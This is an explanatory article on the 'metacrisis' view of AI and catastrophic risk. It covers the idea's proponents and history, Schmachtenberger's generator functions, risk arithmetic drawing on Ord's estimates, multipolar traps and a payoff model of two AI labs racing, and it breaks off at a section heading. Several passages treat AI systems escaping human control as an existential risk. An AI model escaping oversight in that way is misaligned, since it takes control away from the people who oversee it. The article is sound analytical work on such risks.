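# The Metacrisis View of AI: Shared Causes, Multipolar Traps and Civilizational Design

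## What the metacrisis is and who speaks of it

The term "metacrisis" refers to the claim that the world's major crises arise from a small set of shared causes, and also to the overall condition those causes produce. On this view, climate damage, the danger of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) are symptoms of the same few causes, chiefly competition in which companies and states gain by pushing costs and risks onto everyone else. A treaty or an invention may relieve one symptom, but the causes remain and produce new dangers, and sometimes the remedy becomes a danger too. Proponents see AI as both a risk in itself and a multiplier of the other risks. They conclude that only a deliberate redesign of the economy, government and culture can bring about what they call the third attractor, a stable future that is neither catastrophe nor centralized oppression.

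The better-known term "polycrisis" refers to several crises that worsen each other, without implying that they share a cause. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the most prominent advocate of the metacrisis view, illustrates the difference in McGilchrist, Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger's *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis* (2023), the record of a conversation at Oxford. He argues that after the Second World War, nuclear deterrence and a new global financial order kept the superpowers from fighting each other, but the economic growth that came with that order has since pushed industry past several of the planet's ecological limits. "Polycrisis" is enough to describe one problem leading to another. "Metacrisis" adds that both problems have a common underlying cause. Life Itself's *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis*, a white paper from a group sympathetic to the idea, compares the polycrisis to symptoms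 and the metacrisis to the illness behind them. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that the crises share a cause, which is the point in dispute, since a patient with many symptoms may have several illnesses.

### People and organizations

Schmachtenberger has set out his ideas mostly in long video interviews, some of which have drawn hundreds of thousands of views, according to Jonah's *Metacrisis*, an online survey of the subject. A good part of the metacrisis view therefore exists as loose, unscripted speech. He is a founder of the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Foresight Institute's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a short profile, describes the institute's aim as a "mature global civilization" that can handle exponential technologies (the view's name for technologies that multiply in power and spread to ever more users) while avoiding both catastrophes and dystopias.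 Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute* lists research on catastrophic risk and civilizational collapse, experiments with alternative forms of governance, and white papers that circulate privately, so outsiders can judge only part of the institute's work.

Its public outlet is the Consilience Project, an online publication that began during the COVID pandemic, according to a staff member in the podcast episode *Redefining Progress*. Its main subject is sensemaking, meaning how people and institutions work out together what is true and what matters. According to The Consilience Project's *About the Project*, the site relies entirely on donations, carries no advertising, and publishes articles without individual bylines so that readers focus on the content. New articles no longer come out regularly, according to the 2026 version of the page.

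The Civilization Research Institute itself published one substantial paper, *Reality Check*, in January 2025. *Reality Check* surveys past attempts to improve the world, from the environmental movement to nuclear arms control, and argues that the best available methods of making change are insufficient and "are themselves primary causes of the metacrisis." Two of its examples are AI companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to protect the world from market-driven AI and then became a competitor in the market. Anthropic split off from OpenAI over safety, took money from Google and Amazon, and became another competitor. Hagens and Schmachtenberger (2024) had already discussed the general worry in a podcast, describing problem-solving as a "racket" when each solution creates the next problem.

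*Reality Check* seldom compares the world with a remedy to the world without it, as it must to show that the remedy did net harm. This weakness matters for the whole view. On nuclear weapons, for instance, the paper compares today's arsenal with the one at the beginning of the Cold War, when very few such weapons existed. That comparison cannot separate the effect of arms control from the effect of the arms race that diplomats were trying to slow. The paper is more convincing about a success it admits, the campaign against Guinea worm disease, which relied on water filters, hygiene and education. No large industry profited from the parasite, so nobody powerful fought the campaign. This supports the narrower thesis that problems are much harder to solve when strong interests depend on them. Beyond this paper, neither Schmachtenberger's institute nor the Consilience Project seems to have released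 much new work in 2025 or 2026.

Three other names come up constantly. Nate Hagens left Wall Street to study energy and the environment, and he hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*, on which Schmachtenberger has been a frequent guest. He describes the world economy as a "superorganism" that turns as much energy as possible into goods, services and status, and says a temporary windfall of fossil fuels has made it too large to sustain. He uses the word metacrisis only now and then, but people who discuss the metacrisis widely share his account of an economy that nobody steers. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, co-founded the institute and the Consilience Project with Schmachtenberger. In his 2022 article *Education is the Metacrisis*, he locates the problem in how each generation passes on its culture, and divides it into crises of meaning, sensemaking, capability and legitimacy.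 Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster, co-founded Perspectiva, a London organization concerned with the inner side of social change. In *Tasting the Pickle* (2021), he offers ten "flavours" of the metacrisis and doubts that any single map of it is enough.

### Where the word comes from

The idea of a metacrisis predates the term. In 1970 the Club of Rome, an informal international group of scientists, educators and business leaders, drew up a research proposal on what it called the "problematique." The proposal, *The Predicament of Mankind*, lists 49 "Continuous Critical Problems," among them population growth, urban slums, pollution and weapons of war, and argues that nobody can solve them one at a time. It gives the example of lower death rates in poor countries, which it says had brought more poverty and overpopulation. The Club called the result a "meta-system of problems."

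The Club's account is nearer to polycrisis than to metacrisis, because it traced the predicament mainly to interactions among the problems. The remark that people make matters worse by cutting reality into separate problems hints at a common cause. The planner Hasan Ozbekhan led the proposal, but the Club dropped his plan in favor of a computer-modeling project at MIT under Dennis Meadows, according to the website Laetus in Praesens. The MIT work led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which named exponential growth in population and resource use as common causes.

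"Metacrisis" was rare before 2010, and academic authors gave it narrow meanings such as a political stalemate in the Middle East. A 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw on innovation and sustainability is among the first to use it for the state of the world. The term may not have a single inventor, since an undated article in Integral Leadership Review, *The Cybernetics of Crisis and the Challenge of Sustainability*, apparently from the years of the financial crisis, also describes a "meta-crisis" of sustainability. Lane and van der Leeuw hold that the financial, energy and climate crises share an origin in the way society organizes innovation. The University of Lausanne's *The Innovation Society, Sustainability, and ICT*, a summary of the research project behind the paper, describes a feedback loop in which new products change how people organize their lives, the changes create new needs,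 and the needs lead to further products, with side effects on society and the environment at each turn. In slides from the same year, *Complexity Perspectives in Innovation and Social Change*, van der Leeuw (2011) concluded that innovation threatens sustainability and that the only way out is to innovate differently.

Around 2015 the word "metacrisis" appeared in two unrelated circles. One was a series of conferences that brought together integral theory and critical realism. Integral theory, developed by the American writer Ken Wilber, sorts every subject into four quadrants by whether it concerns individuals or groups and whether it is seen from inside or outside. Critical realism, which the philosopher Roy Bhaskar founded, holds that real but hidden mechanisms generate the events people observe. In *Metatheory for the 21st Century*, an anthology from the conferences, the editors preferred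 "metacrisis" to "polycrisis" because they wanted to include the inner side of events. P2P Foundation's *Meta-Crisis* reproduces a passage in which Mervyn Hartwig and his co-authors say that polycrisis covers the objective links between crises, while metacrisis also includes human interpretation and meaning.

The other circle was Christian political thought. In *The Politics of Virtue* (2016), the theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst wrote of a "meta-crisis of liberalism," and blamed economic instability, social disorder and ecological damage on a view of human beings as isolated individuals pursuing wealth, power and pleasure. Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, gave perhaps the neatest definition in his review of the book. Perspectiva's *How to Think About the Meta-Crisis without Getting Too Excited* quotes the passage, in which a system in meta-crisis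 goes from one crisis to the next without recognizing "the underlying mechanisms that subvert its own logic."

Schmachtenberger probably took the word "metacrisis" from the integral circle, in which Stein had been active. He then combined it with research on risks that could end civilization and with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Jonah thinks a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander probably influenced him. The essay popularized the term "multipolar trap" for competition that leaves all parties worse off. Schmachtenberger drew on this mixture for his own term, "generator function," which means an underlying cause that keeps producing new catastrophic risks.

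### Outer and inner accounts

Because of this history, the word has two meanings that do not quite fit together. In outer accounts, the shared causes are incentives, competition and physical limits. In inner accounts, they are how people think, what they value and what gives their lives meaning. Most authors accept some causes of both kinds but disagree about which kind has to change before the other can.

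The Oxford conversation of September 2023 put the disagreement on record. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist began with the two halves of the brain. He says that the left hemisphere attends narrowly to things we want to grasp, that the right attends broadly to everything else, and that healthy cultures use both. He believes that Greece, Rome and now the modern West each drifted toward the left hemisphere's outlook, in which the world is a set of separate parts to use and control. In *A Revolution in Thought*, McGilchrist (2024) accordingly traces the crises to "a way of thinking about ourselves and the world." Even if he is right about the brain, it is a large step from the attention of individuals to the fall of Rome, and his argument for that step relies mostly on analogy.

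John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, spoke of a "meaning crisis." He said that religious traditions once taught people to see through their own self-deception, and that people now do not know where to go for wisdom. He suggested that players find in video games what ordinary life no longer gives them: a story with a goal, rules that make sense, a way to improve and a state of absorption. He also cited a 2019 British survey in which 80 percent of people found their lives meaningless, but he did not name the source.

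Schmachtenberger agreed with much of this but said that societies compete with each other in war, population and technology. A society that treats people, nature and even religion as means to power will tend to extract more, grow faster and arm itself better, so its rivals must copy it or lose. Native Americans' values, he said, did not protect them from colonizers with stronger weapons. Competition would spread the outlook that McGilchrist deplores even if most people disliked it. He told the other two that "promoting wisdom where it will always lose game-theoretically is not that interesting." McGilchrist conceded that defectors are a problem and wondered whether persuading some 3 percent of the world's influential people might be enough. Schmachtenberger answered that influential people may be the hardest to persuade, given what it took to become influential.

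The argument is a good one against relying on inner change alone, but it does not show that inner causes are secondary. It depends on the word "always," and some communities do hold competition in check. Rowson cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without ruining them, and he argues that trust, understanding and education help make such cooperation possible. In the Life Itself white paper, Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell go further and argue that culture is the deeper cause, because a belief in material progress and in human separateness from nature lies behind the competition itself. The two camps disagree about whether competition, once under way, continues regardless of what the competitors believe. If it does, a wiser culture will not stop it without rules that also bind rivals.

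The claims about AI come mostly from the outer account. Pollock and Bell count runaway AI among the results of modern culture, but the detailed argument comes from Schmachtenberger, who argues that a company that puts safety before speed will lose ground to one that does the reverse, whatever its staff believe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023) also examines how AI speeds up the whole metacrisis. A test of the metacrisis view of AI therefore has to follow the outer account, and turn to the inner one where it bears on a remedy.

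### The terms of the AI debate

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss so severe that humanity could never recover its prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that also includes global disasters from which people could recover. General AI means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, unlike a program built for one task such as playing chess. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, or goals that are good. These can differ, because a system might faithfully serve a user whose goals are terrible.

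Mainstream AI safety is the research and policy work that treats dangerous AI as a distinct problem, to be reduced by technical methods, testing, regulation and agreements. Its researchers already share the metacrisis theorists' worries about races between developers and failures of coordination. In *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, Jonah argues that the two groups differ more in how they regard modern civilization. Textbooks on AI governance tend to assume that industrial society has on balance brought progress, whereas Schmachtenberger considers civilization itself misaligned with human values and would expect the AI it builds to be misaligned too. Jonah, who is sympathetic to the metacrisis view, also notes that its theorists seldom develop detailed policy proposals for governments or companies.

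## The claim that catastrophic risks share a few causes

### The generator functions

Schmachtenberger states the shared causes most compactly in *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a page on his website, Civilization Emerging. The page deals only with "human induced" risks and traces all of them to two generator functions. The first is "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." A rivalrous game is any contest in which a person, company or country can get ahead at the expense of outsiders or of something everyone shares. To self-terminate is to destroy the conditions of one's own survival.

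Rutt and Schmachtenberger's *Transcript of Episode 7*, from Jim Rutt's podcast, gives the reasoning. Animals compete too, but their advantages evolve slowly and on all sides. When some lions become faster, they eat the slower gazelles, so the next generation of gazelles is faster too. The strongest lion is also at most about twice as powerful as an ordinary one. But people invent advantages too quickly for prey or forests to adapt. A lion that suddenly became a thousand times faster would eat all the gazelles and then starve. Technology also makes people unequal in power, since a head of state with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than a private citizen can. Rivals copy and improve on each new weapon or technique, so everyone's power keeps rising. If every contest does some harm to bystanders or nature, and the harm grows with the contestants' power, the total must eventually exceed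 what a finite world can absorb.

The step from power to harm is doubtful. Sulphur dioxide emissions in the United States have fallen steeply since 1970, while the economy has grown several times over, because regulations made polluters clean their smoke. Growing power raises the harm people could do, but rules and inventions affect how much they actually do, so the "law" is better read as a tendency.

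The second generator function concerns the effect of the things people build on the living world. An engine is complicated, in that engineers can understand it from its parts and it cannot repair itself. A forest is complex, in that its parts adjust to each other and it can grow back after a fire. Industrial society takes materials from complex living systems and returns waste that they cannot process, so resources run down and pollution builds up. As the built world spreads, it becomes more fragile and more interconnected, and the living world it depends on loses its ability to recover. Civilization Emerging relates this to the fall of earlier civilizations and adds that the present one is the first global one. This kind of failure does not require rivalry, since even a single world state could exhaust its own soils.

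The page presents a third idea as underlying both functions. Science has given people a good theory of causation, and with it great power, but they have no equally well-founded theory of choice. Without one, they fall back on game theory and try to win.

In a 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger described the root differently. Hagens suggested that the underlying driver was the growth compulsion of the world market. Schmachtenberger answered that "narrow goal-achieving is the underlying generative dynamic" and that growth is its by-product. A narrow goal serves a limited group, for a limited time, by a few measures. Someone who wants security builds up a surplus, which makes a neighbor relatively less secure, so the neighbor builds one up too. The whole economy grows, although nobody was aiming for that. As an example of a narrow goal, he described an anti-hunger agency whose budget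 depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilizer and pesticides raise that number, but they also damage topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Near the end of the conversation, he also endorsed the physicist David Bohm's candidate for the root, a consciousness that perceives parts instead of wholes.

These versions overlap but are not equivalent. A world government that cared only about economic output would have a narrow goal and no rivals. Two laboratories that sincerely wanted the good of all humanity might still race, because neither trusted the other to finish first. Schmachtenberger comes close to this case when he describes developers who want to win because they consider themselves the ethical ones. The remedy depends on which version is right. If the root is rivalry, the remedy is an agreement that binds the rivals. Narrow goals would call for institutions with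 wider duties, and a fault in perception would call for a different kind of education. The first generator function is the most specific of the candidates, and most of the argument about AI depends on it.

### The overdetermination argument

Schmachtenberger thinks that on civilization's present course, catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than it needs. When two gunmen are each about to fire a fatal shot, stopping one does not save the victim. He likewise sees many possible routes to catastrophe, and expects new ones to keep opening while their common source remains. On this view, closing one route gains only "a tiny bit of time," as he told Hagens, and the main effort should go to the source.

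The gunmen analogy is a poor guide to how much time removing one risk would gain, because the gunmen's shots are certain to kill, while catastrophic risks are probabilities. Suppose there are ten independent risks, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of ending civilization. Because these chances are so small, the total annual risk is close to their sum, P = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀, or 1 percent. The expected wait until catastrophe is 1/P, or 100 years. Removing one risk lowers the total to 0.9 percent and raises the wait to 111 years. Eleven years is little to gain from eliminating all danger of nuclear war, for example, so Schmachtenberger is right in this case.

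Suppose the total is still 1 percent a year, but one risk accounts for 0.55 percent and the other nine for 0.05 percent each. Removing the largest leaves 0.45 percent a year and an expected wait of 222 years. In general, removing a risk that makes up a share s of the total multiplies the expected wait by 1/(1 − s).

| Starting risks and change | Total per year | Expected wait | Chance of catastrophe within a century |
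|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.1%, no change | 1.00% | 100 years | 63% |
| Ten of 0.1%, one removed | 0.90% | 111 years | 60% |
| Ten of 0.1%, each cut by a tenth | 0.90% | 111 years | 60% |
| One of 0.55% and nine of 0.05%, a small one removed | 0.95% | 105 years | 62% |
| One of 0.55% and nine of 0.05%, the largest removed | 0.45% | 222 years | 36% |

So the conclusion that removing one risk achieves little depends on how the total risk is divided among the individual risks. The third row shows a comparison that proponents seldom make: weakening the common cause enough to cut all ten risks by a tenth adds the same 11 years as removing one of them. Whether it is easier to make the whole world a little less competitive or to eliminate one danger is a practical question. With the unequal risks, reforming the common cause would have to cut every risk by 55 percent to match removing the largest.

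When risks are removed one after another, each removal also adds more time than the one before. With ten equal risks, the first removal adds 11 years to the expected wait for a catastrophe and the second adds 14. The ninth, which leaves a single risk, adds 500. Judging the method by its first result would therefore lead people to abandon it too early.

Real risks are probably far from equal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about one in six. He put the risk from AI that escapes human control at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. If the risks are independent, removing AI from his list cuts the total roughly in half, from about 18 percent to 9, while removing nuclear war hardly changes it. Ord warned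 that any of the figures could be wrong by a factor of three. If the AI risk were one in thirty, removing it would lower the total only from about 12 percent to 9. The estimates are one person's judgment from 2020, and they exclude disasters from which humanity could recover, among which nuclear war would count for much more. Even so, a careful observer can accept the long list of dangers and think that one of them deserves most of the attention.

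Ord's figures don't refute the claim about a common source, since AI could be the largest risk because its developers are rivals. They also don't refute the premise that new risks will keep appearing, which is the stronger part of the overdetermination argument. Whether the total risk falls depends on how quickly new risks appear and how quickly safety work removes them. If the total starts at 1 percent and competition adds a new 0.1 percent risk every ten years, safety work that removes one such risk every ten years keeps the total at 1 percent. If safety work removes one every five years, the total falls by half in fifty years. Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and advanced AI all arrived within one lifetime, and people have not fully removed any of the dangers they brought, which supports Schmachtenberger's view. Ord himself assigns a one in thirty risk to dangers that nobody has foreseen.

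Delay also gives people more years to work on the remaining risks or their common cause, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. Schmachtenberger seems to accept this for AI. In the 2023 conversation, he hoped enough people would agree to slow its development and use the time to work out the rest.

### Rivalry in five cases

Specific cases are a better test of whether the risks have a common source than general statements are. That question is separate from how much time a remedy gains.

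The words "human induced" exclude asteroid impacts. This is reasonable because contests between people don't cause them, and it weakens the theory little because Ord put the danger from asteroids and comets at about one in a million for the century. The second generator function still affects how much damage an impact would do. If dust filled the sky, a society that depends on a few grain-exporting regions and long supply chains would suffer more than one with local reserves.

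The theory partly explains the risk of an accidental nuclear launch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be false. Rivalry explains why the missiles existed and why he had only minutes to decide, but it does not explain the faulty warning. Better sensors, longer decision times and a direct line between governments reduce the danger even while the governments remain enemies.

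The thinning of the ozone layer began with ignorance. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, and for decades nobody knew that they destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere. A monopoly could have made the same mistake. Rivalry became a factor later, when producers resisted regulation. Governments still signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, during the Cold War, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

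An engineered pandemic could begin in several ways, and rivalry explains some better than others. It explains the Soviet Union's large secret biological weapons program well. It explains a laboratory accident less well, and it hardly explains an attack by a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, because a group that hopes to bring on the end of the world is not trying to outcompete a rival. All of these cases involve technology that puts great destructive power into fewer hands.

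The metacrisis view and mainstream AI safety most need to agree about AI systems that escape control. Competition makes such an escape more likely because hurried developers test less. But a developer with no competitors could still build a system with unintended goals if nobody knew how to specify or check its goals. This technical problem would remain after the race ended, though people would have more time to solve it.

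Rivalry therefore contributes to four of the five risks, but each of those four could also lead to disaster without it. This makes rivalry a risk factor in the medical sense, like smoking, which raises the chance of many diseases but is not the only cause of any of them. Reducing such a factor can be very worthwhile, but Schmachtenberger makes a stronger claim when he calls all the risks symptoms.

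A cause that is present everywhere also cannot explain why people averted some dangers and not others. States and companies were competing both when they agreed to phase out CFCs and while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising, so some other difference must explain the results. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas nearly the whole world economy ran on fossil fuels.

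A defender can reply that oxygen is present at every fire and is still necessary for burning. That is true, and firefighters sometimes put out a fire by cutting off its air. But to find out why one house burned and its neighbor did not, an investigator looks at the wiring. The aftermath of the Montreal Protocol gives the defender a better reply. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so one solution produced the next problem, as the theory predicts. In 2016, however, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons as well, a second success for the ordinary method.

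Rutt put the general form of this objection to Schmachtenberger, suggesting that democracies could perhaps stop money from buying political influence and make polluters pay the full cost of their damage without replacing the whole system. He pointed out that the commons Elinor Ostrom studied had rivalrous economies around them. Schmachtenberger answered that such a repair is impossible in principle. One reason he had given earlier in the conversation was that a strong incentive to cause harm also gives someone the means and the motive to undermine the law against it. This often happens, but the ozone treaty is evidence that such repairs are possible. It may have succeeded because the large producers expected to profit from the substitutes. If so, reformers can sometimes change what is profitable, giving companies a reason to support the law.

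### Maps with several causes

Researchers who study polycrisis map the links between crises instead of looking for one source. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) reserve the term "global polycrisis" for crises that are entangled across several global systems and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. In their model, a slow-moving stress weakens a system such as food supply or finance, and then a fast-moving trigger event pushes it out of balance. They name three ways crises in different systems become connected: common stresses, which weaken several systems at once; domino effects, in which one crisis sets off another; and feedbacks between systems. For example, they describe a possible feedback loop in which economic turmoil, nationalist authoritarianism and declining international cooperation reinforce each other until they lead to mass violence.

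Only the pathway of common stresses resembles the metacrisis idea, and the other two call for different remedies. If a war cuts off grain exports, for example, grain reserves can keep hunger from spreading abroad even though the cause of the war remains. Lawrence and colleagues say that not every crisis is significantly connected to every other, and they warn against stretching the term "polycrisis" to cover all of humanity's problems. They agree with Schmachtenberger that entangled crises "cannot be resolved individually." A person can therefore believe the world needs coordinated remedies without believing in generator functions.

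The two schools also study different things. *Global polycrisis* defines a crisis as an event that seriously harms many people within a short time. The Cuban Missile Crisis does not qualify because it created only the risk of such an event. Polycrisis researchers can check a causal map of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change against events. The metacrisis is mostly about catastrophes that have not happened, so its proponents must argue from mechanisms and smaller past disasters. This gives them weaker evidence, a problem shared by anyone who studies extinction risks.

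A second body of work is closer to the metacrisis view. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps* summarizes a 2023 paper by a team led by Peter Søgaard Jørgensen at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. The team borrows the idea of a trap from evolutionary biology. In such a trap, a behavior that once solved a problem becomes harmful at a larger scale, but people can no longer give it up. For example, hospitals, surgery and livestock farming came to rely on antibiotics, resistance spread faster than anyone could monitor it, and medicine now depends on drugs that are losing their effect. The paper identifies 14 traps, including growth for its own sake, division between nations, disinformation and existential technology, and places 12 of them in an advanced phase.

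The traps fall into three families, each with its own self-reinforcing loop. In the global family, larger and more specialized societies need more resources and connections, which makes them grow further. In the technology family, people respond to the problems one invention causes by inventing something else. In the structural family, the world changes faster than information about the changes can spread, so decisions that make sense locally do damage elsewhere. The technology loop is close to Schmachtenberger's account of remedies that create new problems. The global loop differs from his first generator function because it begins with successful cooperation. Societies became able to damage the planet partly because so many people had learned to work together. Conflict is only one of five mechanisms that lock societies into a trap, along with constraints, tipping points, the permanence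 of some inventions, and mismatches between local action and global effects.

According to Globaia, 93 percent of the interactions between pairs of traps make matters worse. This supports the belief that one-sided remedies will often disappoint, but the figure counts weak links the same as strong ones. The list also mixes causes with results, since it includes both short-termism, which is a way of making decisions, and contagion, which happens to people. The framework treats four traps as hubs, including division, and suggests that progress on a hub would weaken many other traps. This is a more modest version of the metacrisis strategy and easier to test, because it involves finding the few links that matter most without assuming that they share one root cause.

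### Capitalism as the common cause

Critics on the left object that the common cause is simply capitalism. Lawrence and colleagues cite the argument that the word "polycrisis" hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's troubles, and *Metacrisis* attributes a similar complaint to Marxist thinkers. The criticism was aimed at the term "polycrisis", but it also applies to "generator functions". In a capitalist economy, firms must make a profit or lose their investors, so each has reason to expand, cut costs and leave others to deal with the damage. A Marxist would add that the term "rivalrous dynamics" makes this sound like a fact of nature, when particular people own the firms, gain from the arrangement and defend it.

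Schmachtenberger answers that environmental harm and the pursuit of narrow goals also occurred under communism and feudalism. The historical record supports his main point. Kings and city-states fought and armed themselves long before modern capitalism. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and its planners nearly dried up the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. A Marxist can reply that the Soviet government was under military pressure from richer capitalist states. That pressure helps explain the warheads, but it is a less convincing explanation for the damage to the Aral Sea.

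The Marxist has a better case on AI companies, and Schmachtenberger supplies much of it. In his conversation with Hagens, he said that developers neglect risk because they have a duty to maximize profit for shareholders, because limited liability lets a company pay a fine while its directors pay nothing, and because early revenue pays for lobbying. These pressures all belong to corporate capitalism, and legislators could change them without ending every form of competition. The contest between governments over military AI has other causes and would continue under public ownership. For example, a law that made directors personally liable for foreseeable harm would restrain companies but give military commanders no reason to slow down.

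## What a multipolar trap is and how one ends

The harm that concerns metacrisis theorists comes from the multipolar trap, a situation in which each party's best move leads to a result that is worse for all, and no party can escape on its own. The "poles" are the competing parties, and nobody above them has the power to impose a better result. Rivalry alone does not produce this harm, since many contests leave everyone better off.

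Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes how such a trap develops. People compete for something, say profit, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing another good, say clean water. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or fail. In the end everyone has about the same rank as before, but the water is dirtier, and the process repeats when another sacrifice becomes possible. Alexander names the process after Moloch, a god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He does not think anyone controls it, and personifying it makes that easier to notice.

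One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Others follow him. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, while those still using filters earn $300. A voluntary pact has the same weakness, because each farmer does best when all the others sign and he does not.

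The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes the end state as a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own move while the others keep theirs. The site's example is scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications. The total grant money stays the same, but anyone who stops loses out to those who continue.

Schmachtenberger emphasizes compulsion, arguing in Schmachtenberger and Hagens that a company that paid the full environmental cost of its materials would price itself out of the market, so "either everybody has to, or nobody can." This is too strong for Alexander's lake. If 400 farms run filters and 600 do not, the 400 earn $100 each, whereas they would earn nothing if nobody filtered. Any pact of more than 300 farms leaves its members better off than no pact. The outsiders earn more, at $400 each, but the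 pact fails only if they can use that advantage to undersell the members or buy them out. Schmachtenberger has this harsher kind of competition in mind, but not all competition works this way.

His example is the plough, which he offers as a thought experiment, not as the history of an actual people. To plough with animals, farmers must castrate a bull and drive it with a whip. A people who believe in the spirit of the buffalo refuse because they cannot accept beating one all day. Their neighbors adopt the plough, harvest a surplus, grow in number, survive the bad years and win when the two groups clash. A technology that gives such an advantage becomes "obligate," meaning that everyone must adopt it or something comparable.

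An obligate technology is a trap only if it also leaves everyone worse off than if all had refused it. Writing spread partly because states with clerks could organize better than states without them, but few people regret literacy. Farming is more debatable, since skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post that answers the essay example by example, accepts that farming may have made life worse but attributes this more to ignorance about diet than to competition.

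### Related ideas

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest multipolar trap. Two players each have a move that is best for them whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had.

In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter deserts only if he expects the other to desert. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one and a bad one, and to leave the bad one, the players need only a reason to trust each other.

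In a tragedy of the commons, many users share a resource that each has reason to overuse, as in the lake example. It is usually a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. In an arms race, each side builds up its weapons because the other does. An arms race may be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, or neither if one side wants a war of conquest.

"Multipolar trap" is a looser term that covers all of these when the result is worse for everyone involved and no one can escape by acting alone. Alexander and Schmachtenberger add selection over time, in which those who refuse to compete disappear. *Metacrisis* relates the idea to what economists call coordination failure and credits Alexander with looking for such failures across evolution and world history.

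Using the term "multipolar trap" loosely can hide which remedy a case needs. Alexander imagines a country where custom obliges all citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everybody hates the custom and nobody gains from it. They obey only because they expect the others to enforce it, so it would end if they all learned at once that the others also wanted to stop. Nintil points out that a real family would admit over dinner that the rule was nonsense, and the word would spread. Talking would not change the fish farmers' incentives, because each would still save $300 by switching off his filter.

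The "all" in "worse for all" also covers only the competitors. A price war is a trap for sellers but benefits buyers, which is why most countries ban cartels. Nintil cites the makers of cathode-ray tubes as an example of cooperation defeating Moloch, because they agreed to shrink production in an orderly way when demand was falling. The European Commission fined them about 1.5 billion euros for this in 2012. It is worth asking who outside a trap benefits from it before trying to end it.

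### Two AI labs

A small model of two AI labs illustrates how the same contest can be a trap or not. Each lab can either be careful or race. If both make the same choice, they split a prize worth 100 equally. If only one races, it gets 90 and the careful lab gets 10. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster, which is 2 percent if both are careful, 6 percent if one races and 8 percent if both do. A lab's payoff is its share of the prize minus the chance of disaster times D, the lab's loss from a disaster. If D is 500, a lab that races alone has a payoff of 90 − 0.06 × 500 = 60.

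| Cost of disaster | Both careful | Only one races: the racer | Only one races: the careful lab | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 500 | 40 each | 60 | −20 | 10 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| D = 1,500 | 20 each | 0 | −80 | −70 each | Stag hunt |
| D = 2,500 | 0 each | −60 | −140 | −150 each | Care is always best |

With D at 500, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does (60 beats 40 if the rival is careful, and 10 beats −20 if the rival races). Both labs therefore race and get 10 each, when they could have had 40 each by both being careful. With D at 1,500, a lab does better by matching its rival, so it should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than one in three. With D at 2,500, being careful is better whatever the rival does, so there is no trap.

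Racing always gains a lab 40 of the prize. Against a careful rival, it adds 4 percentage points of risk, which outweighs the gain once D exceeds 40/0.04, or 1,000. Against a rival that is already racing, it adds only 2 points, so the risk doesn't outweigh the gain until D exceeds 40/0.02, or 2,000.

The technology and the prize are the same in every row. Whether there is a trap depends on how large the labs believe the harm, D, to be, because they act on that belief. If both believe D is 500 when it is really 2,500, they will race and each will end up with −150, although they would have lost nothing by being careful. In that case, convincing evidence of the danger could achieve as much as a treaty.

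Disagreement between the labs about D can be as bad as error, because one optimistic lab is enough to start a race. A lab that believes D is 500 will race no matter what. A rival that believes D is 1,500 would prefer mutual care, but if it expects the first lab to race, it will race too, because −70 is better than −80.

D also covers only the lab's own losses. If most of the damage falls on the public, the labs may be in the first row while society as a whole is in the third. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause raise D, which can change the game they face without any agreement between rivals. If D is above 2,500, even two careful labs lose on average, and both would do better not to build the system.

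### Ways out

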